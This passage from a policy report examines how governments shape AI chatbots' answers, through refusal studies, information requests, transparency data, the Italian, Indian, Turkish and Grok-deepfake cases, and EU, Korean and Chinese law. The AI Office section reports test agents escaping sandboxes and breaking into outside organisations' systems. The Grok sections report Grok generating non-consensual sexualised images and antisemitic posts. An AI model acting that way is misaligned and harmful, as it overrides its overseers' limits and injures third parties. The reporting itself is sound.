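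Developers might have deliberately trained their models to follow foreign speech laws everywhere, but such a policy would probably have produced more consistent results. Google's Gemini 3 Pro sometimes replied that it could not write anything that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which make it a crime to insult a monarch, and all six developers tell their users not to break local laws. However, Google's Gemini 3 Flash criticised the Thai king every time, and Gemini 3 Pro made all five flyers against Erdogan, although Turkey enforces its own laws against such criticism. Developers could also obey Thai law with a filter that applies only in Thailand.

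Concern for the user's safety explains more. Each flyer request began with a statement that there was a protest in the country concerned, and none mentioned Australia. A model could reasonably have responded as if the user were in Bangkok or Riyadh, where a flyer might lead to arrest. Most of the models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation. The Board warns that protesters in Brisbane might not get help with a flyer about China, but it did not test any requests about a protest outside the country that the flyer criticised.

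The opinion questions also suggest that safety matters. Models answered 232 times that there were no good reasons to protest against an authority in a restrictive country, and 57% of the rationales mentioned "risk", compared with 12% of the 145 such answers about permissive places. Llama advised against supporting any of the restrictive governments, but it also answered that there were no good reasons to protest against several of their leaders, including Xi. A model that had absorbed a lot of Chinese propaganda would be more likely to endorse the Communist Party. DeepSeek-V3 came close to that, with answers favourable to China's authorities in all 60 cases.

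Caution learned in post-training explains the results for Taiwan better than safety does, since nobody there risks prison for criticising Lai. Developers don't want their models to seem biased, and training a model to be careful with contested subjects could make it refuse anything that involves Taiwan. The difference between Google's two models also points to post-training, if they learned from similar text.

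Training text probably contributes too. Little English text may exist about Cambodia's king, which could make a model hesitant, but English text about Xi is not scarce. Slanted text is a weaker explanation, because the requests were in English and Waight and colleagues found that it had less effect in that language. Reports about Thais imprisoned for insulting their king might also teach a model to associate such criticism with crime, even if the reporters oppose the law. The Board's study could not test this.

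The most likely explanation is general caution from post-training, which the models apply most strongly to places they associate with danger or controversy. The Board says it cannot determine the cause, and Suzor thinks careless testing by developers could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship. The Board did not vary the user's location or language. Researchers could learn more in a follow-up study by requesting two flyers against the same leader, one for a protest in Bangkok and one for a protest in Brisbane.

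Developers have said little in public about the results. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the Associated Press asked several AI companies to respond to the study, but the story quotes none of them. Anthropic and OpenAI did not respond to questions about the study by Waight and colleagues, according to Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026).

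### Sixteen requests for information

The Board looked for government requests, though none would exist if developers had made their models cautious on their own initiative. In 2026 it used freedom-of-information laws, which let people ask public bodies for their records, to question 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK. Asare-Kyei (2026), a member of the Board, describes the replies in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*.

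The Board asked whether each agency had contacted AI companies for any of four purposes:

- to obtain users' prompts, or aggregate data about them
- to obtain the answers that models gave to users
- to have models produce specific information, or not produce it
- to have models reflect or promote certain opinions, or avoid certain perspectives and factual claims

It also asked for the legal basis or policy behind any requests, and for figures and examples. No agency supplied what it asked for.

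Twelve agencies said that they did not have the information or had no relevant policy: all six in Brazil, including the Supreme Federal Court and the Federal Police; three of the four in India; Germany's Federal Network Agency; and Britain's Home Office and communications regulator, Ofcom. South Africa's communications department never replied formally. Britain's technology department said that answering would cost more than the legal limit, and did not reply after the Board narrowed its request.

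London's Metropolitan Police said it had no relevant policy but would neither confirm nor deny holding anything else. It cited national security and the risk of hindering criminal investigations, among other reasons. India's Election Commission refused, citing commercial confidence, trade secrets and intellectual property, and upheld its refusal when the Board appealed.

When an agency says it holds no information, that is some evidence that it made no written requests, though a leaked letter could prove it wrong. The reply covers only the agency's own records, so an official might still have telephoned a company, or another department might have written to one. Having no policy is weaker evidence, because an agency can make requests without one.

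A refusal to confirm or deny that records exist is no evidence either way. If an agency gave this reply only when it had records to hide, the reply would reveal them, so the agency must sometimes give it when it holds nothing. The police reply doesn't suggest that officers secretly asked OpenAI to change ChatGPT's answers. They may just as well hold ordinary requests for a suspect's prompts, or no records at all. The Election Commission's reply is more suggestive because it cited trade secrets, which are a reason to withhold documents that exist. But an agency can also cite an exemption without searching its files.

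The Board picked countries whose governments often approach social media companies and whose information laws work reasonably well. It picked none of the five restrictive countries in the flyer test, so the replies don't show whether Thailand, Saudi Arabia or China has asked for changes to a model. Some governments also make demands openly, such as the orders against Grok.

### What the companies publish

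AI companies publish much more about requests for user data than about requests to change or remove answers. OpenAI and Anthropic both give separate counts for requests for content (prompts and answers), requests for account details such as a name or email address, and emergency requests, where someone's life may be in danger. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page with those from both companies' half-yearly reports.

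| Company and period | Account details | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

The number of government requests to OpenAI rose from 71 to 794 in 18 months. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content. Its report does not list the countries that made the requests, so readers can't tell from it how many came from foreign states. In the same period, Anthropic also received seven requests to preserve data, which do not oblige it to hand anything over. Both companies report US national security requests only in broad ranges.

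Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a worldwide count of government requests to change what its models say. Anthropic's (2026) page of reports, last updated in July, has no category for them. OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests describes how it handles demands to remove or restrict content. Officials must write from a government email address, explain the legal basis and identify the content. OpenAI then considers its own rules, the legal basis and the effect on users' human rights. This procedure suits a demand to remove a particular item better than a demand to make ChatGPT more polite about a king, because officials can't identify answers the model has not yet written.

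One published figure does cover orders about content. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report any binding orders from member states to act against illegal content or provide information. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which covers ChatGPT and its search function, reports no such orders in 2025. This zero is better evidence than a missing category because the company had to look for such orders and count them, but it excludes informal pressure and anything from outside the EU. The law covers only parts of Claude.ai, and the overview of Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) gives no count of orders.

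Google and Meta have reported on government demands for much longer, mainly because of their older products. By early 2025, Google's *Transparency Report* had counted 489,007 government requests since 2011 to remove more than 5.6 million items. Google's *What is a content removal request?* lists reasons that include "government criticism" and "geographical dispute", which covers complaints about how a border or an island's name appears. Foreign governments could easily make the same complaints about a chatbot. But Google says most requests concern YouTube, Web Search and Blogger, and its overview does not mention Gemini. Maynard's *Government Requests to Remove Content from Google* explains that an item in this data is a specific piece of content, such as a web page, video or account. A general instruction about a model's answers would be hard to count in the same way.

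Meta reports user-data requests separately. It received 81,064 from the US in the first half of 2025 and more from India, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. Its reports on content that breaks local law cover Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

The closest published case to a government demanding different answers from a chatbot involves Threads, Meta's text-based social network. In August 2026, Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security told Meta to adjust the Threads algorithms so that fewer people would see posts about a 2025 traffic incident, although the posts did not break Meta's rules. Meta says on its *Content Restrictions Case studies* page that refusing could have led Vietnam to restrict access to the service. Meta removed certain topics from the list of trending subjects in Vietnam, but users there could still find the posts by searching and see them in their feeds.

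## Cases in which governments blocked or investigated a chatbot

A few governments have publicly used court orders, blocks or formal investigations against chatbot developers, so outsiders can compare what officials demanded with what the developer then changed. Four cases are well documented. Two involve Grok, partly because it answers people in public on X, Elon Musk's social network, where officials can see its worst answers.

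### Italy and ChatGPT, 2023

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, told people too little about this collection and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced false statements about people. OpenAI had 20 days to respond and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

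OpenAI responded by switching ChatGPT off in Italy. In April the Garante listed the changes it wanted, and OpenAI restored the service on the 28th, about four weeks after the order.

One concession applied only in Italy, where OpenAI asked users to confirm their age. OpenAI gave people across Europe, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a form to object to the use of their data in training. It also let them ask it to delete false statements about themselves, but said it could not yet correct such statements. None of these concessions required a new model, although the objections could affect what later models learn.

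Italy was a tiny market for OpenAI at the time. The company later said that its fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, which implies revenue of less than €1 million. But the Garante was applying EU law, and regulators in other EU countries could have done the same, so OpenAI risked losing more than the Italian market. The regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT within two weeks. OpenAI also had no European office, so no single country's regulator had the lead. It has since made its Irish company responsible for European users, so Italy would now find it harder to act alone.

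The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. OpenAI had already changed its service in 2023 under the threat of a penalty that it has not had to pay.

### Gemini's answer about Narendra Modi, 2024

In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist, and screenshots showed that it gave more guarded replies about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. On 23 February Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, wrote on X that the answer broke India's rules for online services and several provisions of its criminal law.

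He issued no formal order. But a company that breaks those rules can lose its legal protection against liability for what its users post, and that protection matters a great deal to Google because it owns YouTube. Google said almost at once that it had worked quickly to address the issue, and that Gemini was not always reliable on political topics. Gemini then declined to answer the question.

On 1 March the technology ministry told large platforms to get its permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models in India. Startups and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the permission requirement two weeks later.

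Google also announced on 12 March that Gemini would limit its answers about India's upcoming elections. The Indian complaint had little to do with this, because Google had said in December 2023 that it would restrict election questions ahead of votes around the world. Google was also already nervous about Gemini and politics, and had suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people the day before the minister's post, after criticism in the United States. The complaint probably did change the answer about Modi, since Google responded to it directly.

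### The Turkish order against Grok, July 2025

On 9 July 2025 a Turkish court ordered restrictions on Grok after the chatbot posted vulgar insults about President Erdogan, his late mother and Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Prosecutors had cited a threat to public order and opened a criminal investigation. Insulting the president carries a sentence of up to four years in prison in Turkey. A minister said the government could block Grok altogether if necessary.

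The order covered about 50 posts, and people in Turkey could still reach Grok, though many headlines described the order as a ban on the chatbot.

The order also came after xAI had begun to act. A few days earlier, the company had told Grok in its system message not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Grok then praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks in English, which caused an outcry in the United States and elsewhere. On 8 July xAI said that it was removing inappropriate posts, and it deleted the instruction. This made Grok more polite for users everywhere, but the Turkish court can't have caused the change, because its order came later. The order may have led to particular posts being hidden sooner.

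The European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for the largest online platforms, acted more slowly. On 19 September it sent X questions about Grok, including questions about the antisemitic posts, according to a Commission statement published by IT-Online.

### Grok's sexualised images, January 2026

In late 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in ordinary photographs or put them in sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that users were at one stage generating 190 sexualised images a minute, according to Social Media Today. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

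Governments reacted within days to sexualised deepfakes made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. India sent X a formal notice on 2 January telling it to take the images down and report on its actions within 72 hours, according to The Herald's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). Brazil gave xAI 30 days to stop Grok from spreading fake sexualised content, and authorities in Australia, Canada and Japan made inquiries. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026).

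X took its first step on 9 January, when it announced through Grok that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. The idea was that X could trace people who had given it their card details. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Fortune (2026) that this was unconvincing because people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods.

Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, on 10 January, and Malaysia followed within a day. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, Malaysia had already warned X, and it complained that the company's safeguards relied mostly on users reporting images after the event. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January. Officials in all three countries said they would lift the blocks once X had fixed the problem.

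### What xAI restricted, and where

Late on 14 January, X announced restrictions that depended on how a person accessed Grok. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's X says it will sort of crack down* called the statement "pretty confusing".

| Way of reaching Grok | In every country | Only where such images are illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging the @Grok account on X | No editing of real people into revealing clothing; image tools for paying subscribers only | No generating of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing |
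| The Grok tab inside X | Not clearly stated | The same block |
| The separate Grok app | No new limit | The same block, added in a further update |

The worldwide ban on editing thus covered only one account, though that account's pictures appeared in public. The local block covered more of the product but applied only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as quoted in The Washington Times (2026). xAI did not name the jurisdictions. Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash* reports that the block would extend to the app, and would include Britain if a planned law went ahead.

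X had therefore filtered some parts of the product locally and changed others worldwide. British officials had not asked for a worldwide change. Ofcom noted when it announced its investigation that platforms could protect people in the UK while users elsewhere continued to see the content (reprinted in NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*).

X's restrictions can't be attributed to foreign governments alone, because the company was also under pressure in the United States. California announced its own investigation on the same Wednesday, shortly before X published the restrictions, according to Associated Press' *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026). The state's attorney general issued a cease-and-desist order on 16 January, and 35 American attorneys general wrote to ask xAI how it would prevent such images. Advertisers,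 users and victims were also complaining.

The timing of the decline raises further doubts about how much the blocks achieved. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that about half of 20,000 sampled images from the @Grok account in the last week of December showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%, so most of the drop on X came before the announcement of 14 January. The limit to paying subscribers may explain part of it, and X may have made other, unannounced changes. Indonesia's block began three or four days before the second measurement, so it could have contributed, but X had started to act before any country blocked Grok.

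The geoblock is better evidence of foreign influence, because a company that only wanted to calm its American critics would have had little reason to vary the rules by country. But the announcement doesn't show which government's law X had in mind.

Malaysia and the Philippines restored access in January. Indonesia let Grok resume on 1 February "on a conditional basis and under strict supervision", according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). X had promised in a letter to strengthen its technical safeguards, limit some features, tighten its policies and respond faster to incidents, according to MLex's summary in *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026). In Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*, an Indonesian official calls the promises "a basis for evaluation,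 not the end of supervision". They seem much like what X had already announced publicly, so Indonesia's extra week or more of blocking may have gained it little beyond a written commitment that officials can hold X to.

### Whether the limits held

The morning after the announcement, the Associated Press found that free users could still edit images with a button on X and on Grok's website and app, so the limit to paying subscribers was easy to avoid. A free account in California could also generate images of people in bikinis, but this doesn't show that the geoblock had failed, because X had not said that the block covered California.

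The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes a larger test by Reuters. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and asked Grok to make the images sexual or humiliating. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the subject was especially vulnerable. When they repeated the test on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%).

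Reuters could not tell whether the drop came from a change by xAI or from chance, which is plausible with so few requests. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time. Their developers had prevented this behaviour without any government blocking them, so xAI could have prevented it too.

The British results don't test the geoblock either, because creating such images, or asking someone to create them, became a crime in Britain only on 6 February, after both rounds of testing. The reporters also did not ask for full nudity or sexual acts, so the results can't show how Grok handled the most clearly illegal requests.

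Other researchers found much worse material outside X. AI Forensics reported on 20 January that people could get full nudity and sexual acts from Grok's website and app. It had found apparent images of minors there as late as 19 January and reported them to French regulators. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a separate analysis from mid-January that found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of the user-made content examined.

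In June, Wired found sexualised fakes of famous women that people had made and published with Grok's image generator. xAI removed the links after reporters pointed them out, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

The tests used different prompts and samples, so their rates can't establish a trend. They suggest that X curbed the problem on the public account, which had caused the scandal, but did much less about private use. Governments had mostly reacted to publicly visible output. Malaysia and the Philippines had lifted their blocks by the time Reuters published its results.

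### The Digital Services Act and the British case

The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. Articles 34 and 35 require these platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*).

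The Commission is investigating whether X assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform and did enough to address them, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before introducing features that could greatly change those risks (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The DSA does not tell X which images Grok may produce.

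Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X could argue that a chatbot is a separate product that doesn't belong in a social network's report. Vergnolle replies that each of the three versions of Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, and that the law covers both. If the Commission disagreed, a platform could avoid scrutiny by calling a new feature a separate service.

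British law has a similar limit. Ofcom decided in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot if its users cannot interact with one another through it, it does not search several websites and it cannot produce pornography. Both regulators therefore relied mainly on their powers over the social network that includes Grok. They would have less power over a chatbot whose conversations are private.

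Neither case had produced a ruling by early December 2026. On 3 December, more than ten months after the Commission's investigation began, Vergnolle described it as still open. The Commission must send a company preliminary findings and let it reply before imposing a fine. The maximum fine is 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). A separate EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in the week of 3 December.

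In Britain, Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to have the site blocked. It has not yet issued provisional findings. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties over illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It set aside the question of children's access to pornography because X had fixed a fault in its age checks as soon as Ofcom raised it. An investigation can evidently change a service without a ruling, although that fault had little to do with the Grok images.

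An older case against X suggests what may follow a ruling on Grok. After a two-year investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over matters such as its blue check marks. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposals for fixing those breaches, according to *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (Boursorama, 2026). X is still trying to have the fine annulled. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case and accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach", according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). X could likewise change Grok to satisfy the Commission while fighting a fine with the US government's help, and that fine could be much larger.

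### What a handful of public cases can show

The cases differ in how much of the change a foreign government could have caused.

| Case | Time to the first change | Where the changes applied | What else might explain them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT | 4 weeks | Italy and the rest of Europe | Very little; OpenAI was answering a list of demands |
| India and Gemini | About a day | The Modi answer; election questions in many countries | Google's existing election plans and its trouble over Gemini's pictures |
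| Turkey and Grok | Change began before the order | Everywhere | The outcry over Grok's antisemitic posts |
| Grok's images | 7 days from India's notice | Partly everywhere, partly where illegal | California's investigation and public anger |

Italy is the clearest example of leverage, because the Garante set conditions and OpenAI met enough of them to return. In the image case, foreign governments probably made X act faster and explain itself more, but many Americans wanted the same thing. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether xAI would yield to a demand that its home country opposed.

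All the known changes were also fairly shallow. The developers added or removed forms, refusals, filters and instructions. No government is known to have made a developer retrain a model in these disputes. However, retraining would be harder for outsiders to detect, and xAI did not answer Reuters' questions about what it had changed.

These four cases can't show how often governments succeed, because whether a case becomes public is related to its outcome. If an official telephones a developer and the developer quietly adds a filter, nobody else may ever hear of it. A demand that the developer ignores may also stay private if the government doesn't want to reveal its weakness. Nobody knows which kind of unreported case is more common, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than these cases suggest. Grok is also a poor guide to other chatbots, since its public posts and loose safeguards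 attracted complaints that ChatGPT or Claude might have avoided.

Companies' refusals to cooperate with governments occasionally become public. The clearest example is DeepSeek, though its models are not closed. In January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the company what personal data it collected and how it used them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Italy could restrict access to DeepSeek but could not make it answer the Garante's questions, perhaps because the company had few assets or customers there to lose.

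No developer of a closed frontier model is publicly known to have left a country permanently because of a dispute over the model's answers. The closest case is OpenAI's four-week absence from Italy. Smaller online services, though, can sometimes avoid paying fines by leaving. In *Online Safety Act*, an October letter to a parliamentary committee, Griffiths (2026), who directs Ofcom's work on online safety, explained that the regulator has trouble collecting fines from foreign sites with no assets in Britain. If such a site geoblocks British users, Ofcom cannot get a court to block it merely for failing to pay. Griffiths suggested that Parliament change this.

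## Laws that bind a model before release, and how developers have complied

The EU's AI Act sets duties that a developer must meet to offer a model in Europe, whereas court orders and investigations usually come after a chatbot has caused offence. Most of the Act's duties concern how the company tests, documents and protects the model. Rules like these are the most likely to spread beyond Europe through the Brussels Effect.

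### How the Act reaches a company in California

The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. This gives the regulator a contact in the EU.

The basic duties cover every general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of tasks. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act's preamble says that the copyright duty applies wherever the model was trained, including outside the EU.

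The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion operations a second, would pass that threshold in about 29 days, so closed frontier models are well above it. According to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), developers of systemic-risk models must also test them (including by attacking them to find weaknesses), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

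The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. It can also fine a developer for refusing to provide information or access to a model. The developer in the earlier example, with $50 billion of revenue, would risk a fine of up to $1.5 billion. It could lose more if the Commission used its power to take a model off the market, because its European sales were worth $10 billion a year.

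None of these duties prescribes what a model says about Taiwan or Ukraine. The closest is the duty to address "harmful manipulation", a systemic risk that concerns a model's ability to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

### What is in force in late 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

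The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act. Duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, now begin in December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk systems built into regulated products, they begin in August 2028. The amendments did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, as the National Law Review notes.

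Chatbots have had to tell users that they are machines since August 2026. Companies whose image, audio, video or text generators were on the market before then had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the output, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The ban on "nudification" tools took effect the same day.

### Who signed the code of practice

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter adds detail to the Act's general wording. A developer that follows it must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test the model against that limit, and not go ahead with the model if the risk is unacceptable. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model around the time of release.

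The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. No Chinese developer is on the list. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the rest "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying that the code restricts innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path", Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews.

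A company that refuses to sign the EU code of practice is still bound by the AI Act, so signatures are weak evidence of the EU's leverage over developers. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that already did most of what the code required could reduce its legal risk by signing, with little extra work.

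### What developers changed

| Change | Where it applies | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Worldwide | Mostly. The largest developers had them before 2025, and California now requires them |
| Reports on new models for the AI Office | The report goes to Brussels, but the tests cover the model everyone uses | The tests mostly, the report no |
| Public summaries of training data | Anyone can read them | Perhaps in a shorter form, because California has had a similar law since January 2026 |
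| Marks on AI-generated media | Worldwide, at OpenAI | Partly. OpenAI began marking images in 2024 |
| Incident reports to the Commission | EU | No, although the companies also disclosed some of the incidents publicly |

A safety framework describes how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published their first frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish such a framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. Companies would probably keep their frameworks even if the EU repealed its AI Act.

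xAI is a better test because it was slower. It published a draft framework in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and released one in August, about three weeks after it signed the safety chapter. The timing suggests that the EU made a difference. But xAI had also promised a framework at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and California's bill was close to passing.

European law has had more to do with the summaries of training data, but compliance has been poor. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission was still pursuing developers in September 2026 for not publishing one. The summary describes the types of source and some of the processing. It could help outsiders see whether a developer used a large web archive, but publishing it doesn't require the developer to remove state media or anything else from the data.

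OpenAI marks its media by attaching a signed record of a file's origin and hiding a watermark in the content. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, it has extended both methods to audio and signed a second EU code, on labelling AI-generated content. China has required similar labels since September 2025, so European law is only one of several reasons to build such a system.

### Products that reached Europe late

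AI products have often reached the EU later than the United States. Google opened its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but in the EU only in July, after Ireland's data protection authority asked for more information about privacy. Anthropic opened the Claude website in the United States and Britain in July 2023 and in the EU in May 2024. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 and brought it to the EU and Britain the following February. Meta's assistant arrived in the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after its American launch, following a dispute over training on Europeans' posts. Meta has also refused to license some of its openly published models that handle images to companies based in the EU.

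All these delays began before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect, so the Act was at most an indirect cause. Privacy law better explains the delays to Bard and Meta's assistant, and Britain, which has no AI Act, waited as long as the EU did for Sora. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States on the same day, 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began.

It is hard to tell whether developers have held anything back since. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission declined to say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU. A delay shows that a rule can affect a developer's plans, but it gives European users less and leaves the model unchanged for everyone else.

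### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and mostly concerned safety and copyright. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a step that may come before a formal investigation.

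OpenAI and Anthropic faced harder questions because of incidents during testing that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office asked for more information in November, including how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

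Developers' compliance with the duty to report incidents has been mixed. According to Euronext, Commission officials said both companies had told them about these incidents before the public knew. But the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site where programmers share code (Soares).

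Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the Commission says the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the question is unsettled because the Act is a product law, focused on the moment of sale. If the exemption covers these tests, a developer could keep its most powerful model for internal use and largely escape European supervision.

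By early December the AI Office had announced no fine, recall or restriction under the new powers. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), although the Commission was adding 38 people to the office.

### Whether the law changes models or only documents

People who think that EU law shapes these models can point to the release decision. A signatory has promised not to release a model whose risks it judges unacceptable, and a regulator that can demand access to the model may check that judgement. If a test leads engineers to retrain a model to be worse at manipulating people, every user gets the retrained version. Outsiders would not see this, because the reports are confidential. California's law may also have been influenced by EU law, in which case it is not a fully independent cause.

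The code also affects how a company organises itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the code's commitment to assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and checking that risk management works. It also includes a checklist. A safety team with its own budget and access to the board might stop a release that a weaker team could not, but a company could meet much of the commitment by renaming existing jobs.

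The opposing argument is that developers mostly send the EU descriptions of work they already do. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the code about a year before their models broke into other organisations, so it did not prevent loss of control, which it lists among the main risks. No developer has publicly attributed a change in a closed model's weights to the Act.

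The public evidence so far fits this second view better, but that could change, because four months is very little time for a regulator to finish its first cases. Even if the first view is right, the EU would be influencing a model's dangerous abilities and the developer's safety practices, and would hardly affect the model's political answers.

### South Korea and China

| | EU | South Korea | China |
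|---|---|---|---|
| Duties began | August 2025 | January 2026 | August 2023 |
| Models covered | All general-purpose models, with more duties above 10^25 operations | Safety duties above 10^26 operations | Services offered to the public |
| Foreign developers | Need a representative | The largest need a representative | Need approval in practice |
| Main penalty | 3% of turnover, or removal from the market | 30 million won (about $20,000) | No approval, or a block |
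| Rules on political answers | No | No | Yes |

South Korea's AI Basic Act resembles the EU's AI Act but is much weaker, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A $20,000 fine would matter little to OpenAI, but complying takes little extra work for a company that has already prepared similar documents for the EU and California. Britain has no equivalent law and relies on developers to agree to testing.

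China's pre-release rules go furthest. A company that offers the public a chatbot able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register the model with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard describes how the assessment works. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of those it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set on subjects such as China's political system and history, so it has to give acceptable answers about politics to pass.

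China has approved hundreds of domestic services but no American closed model. Foreign companies that want to sell other products there use a Chinese model instead. Samsung put Baidu's model in the phones it sold in China and Google's in those it sold elsewhere. Tesla chose DeepSeek and ByteDance models for its cars in China and installed Grok in its American ones.

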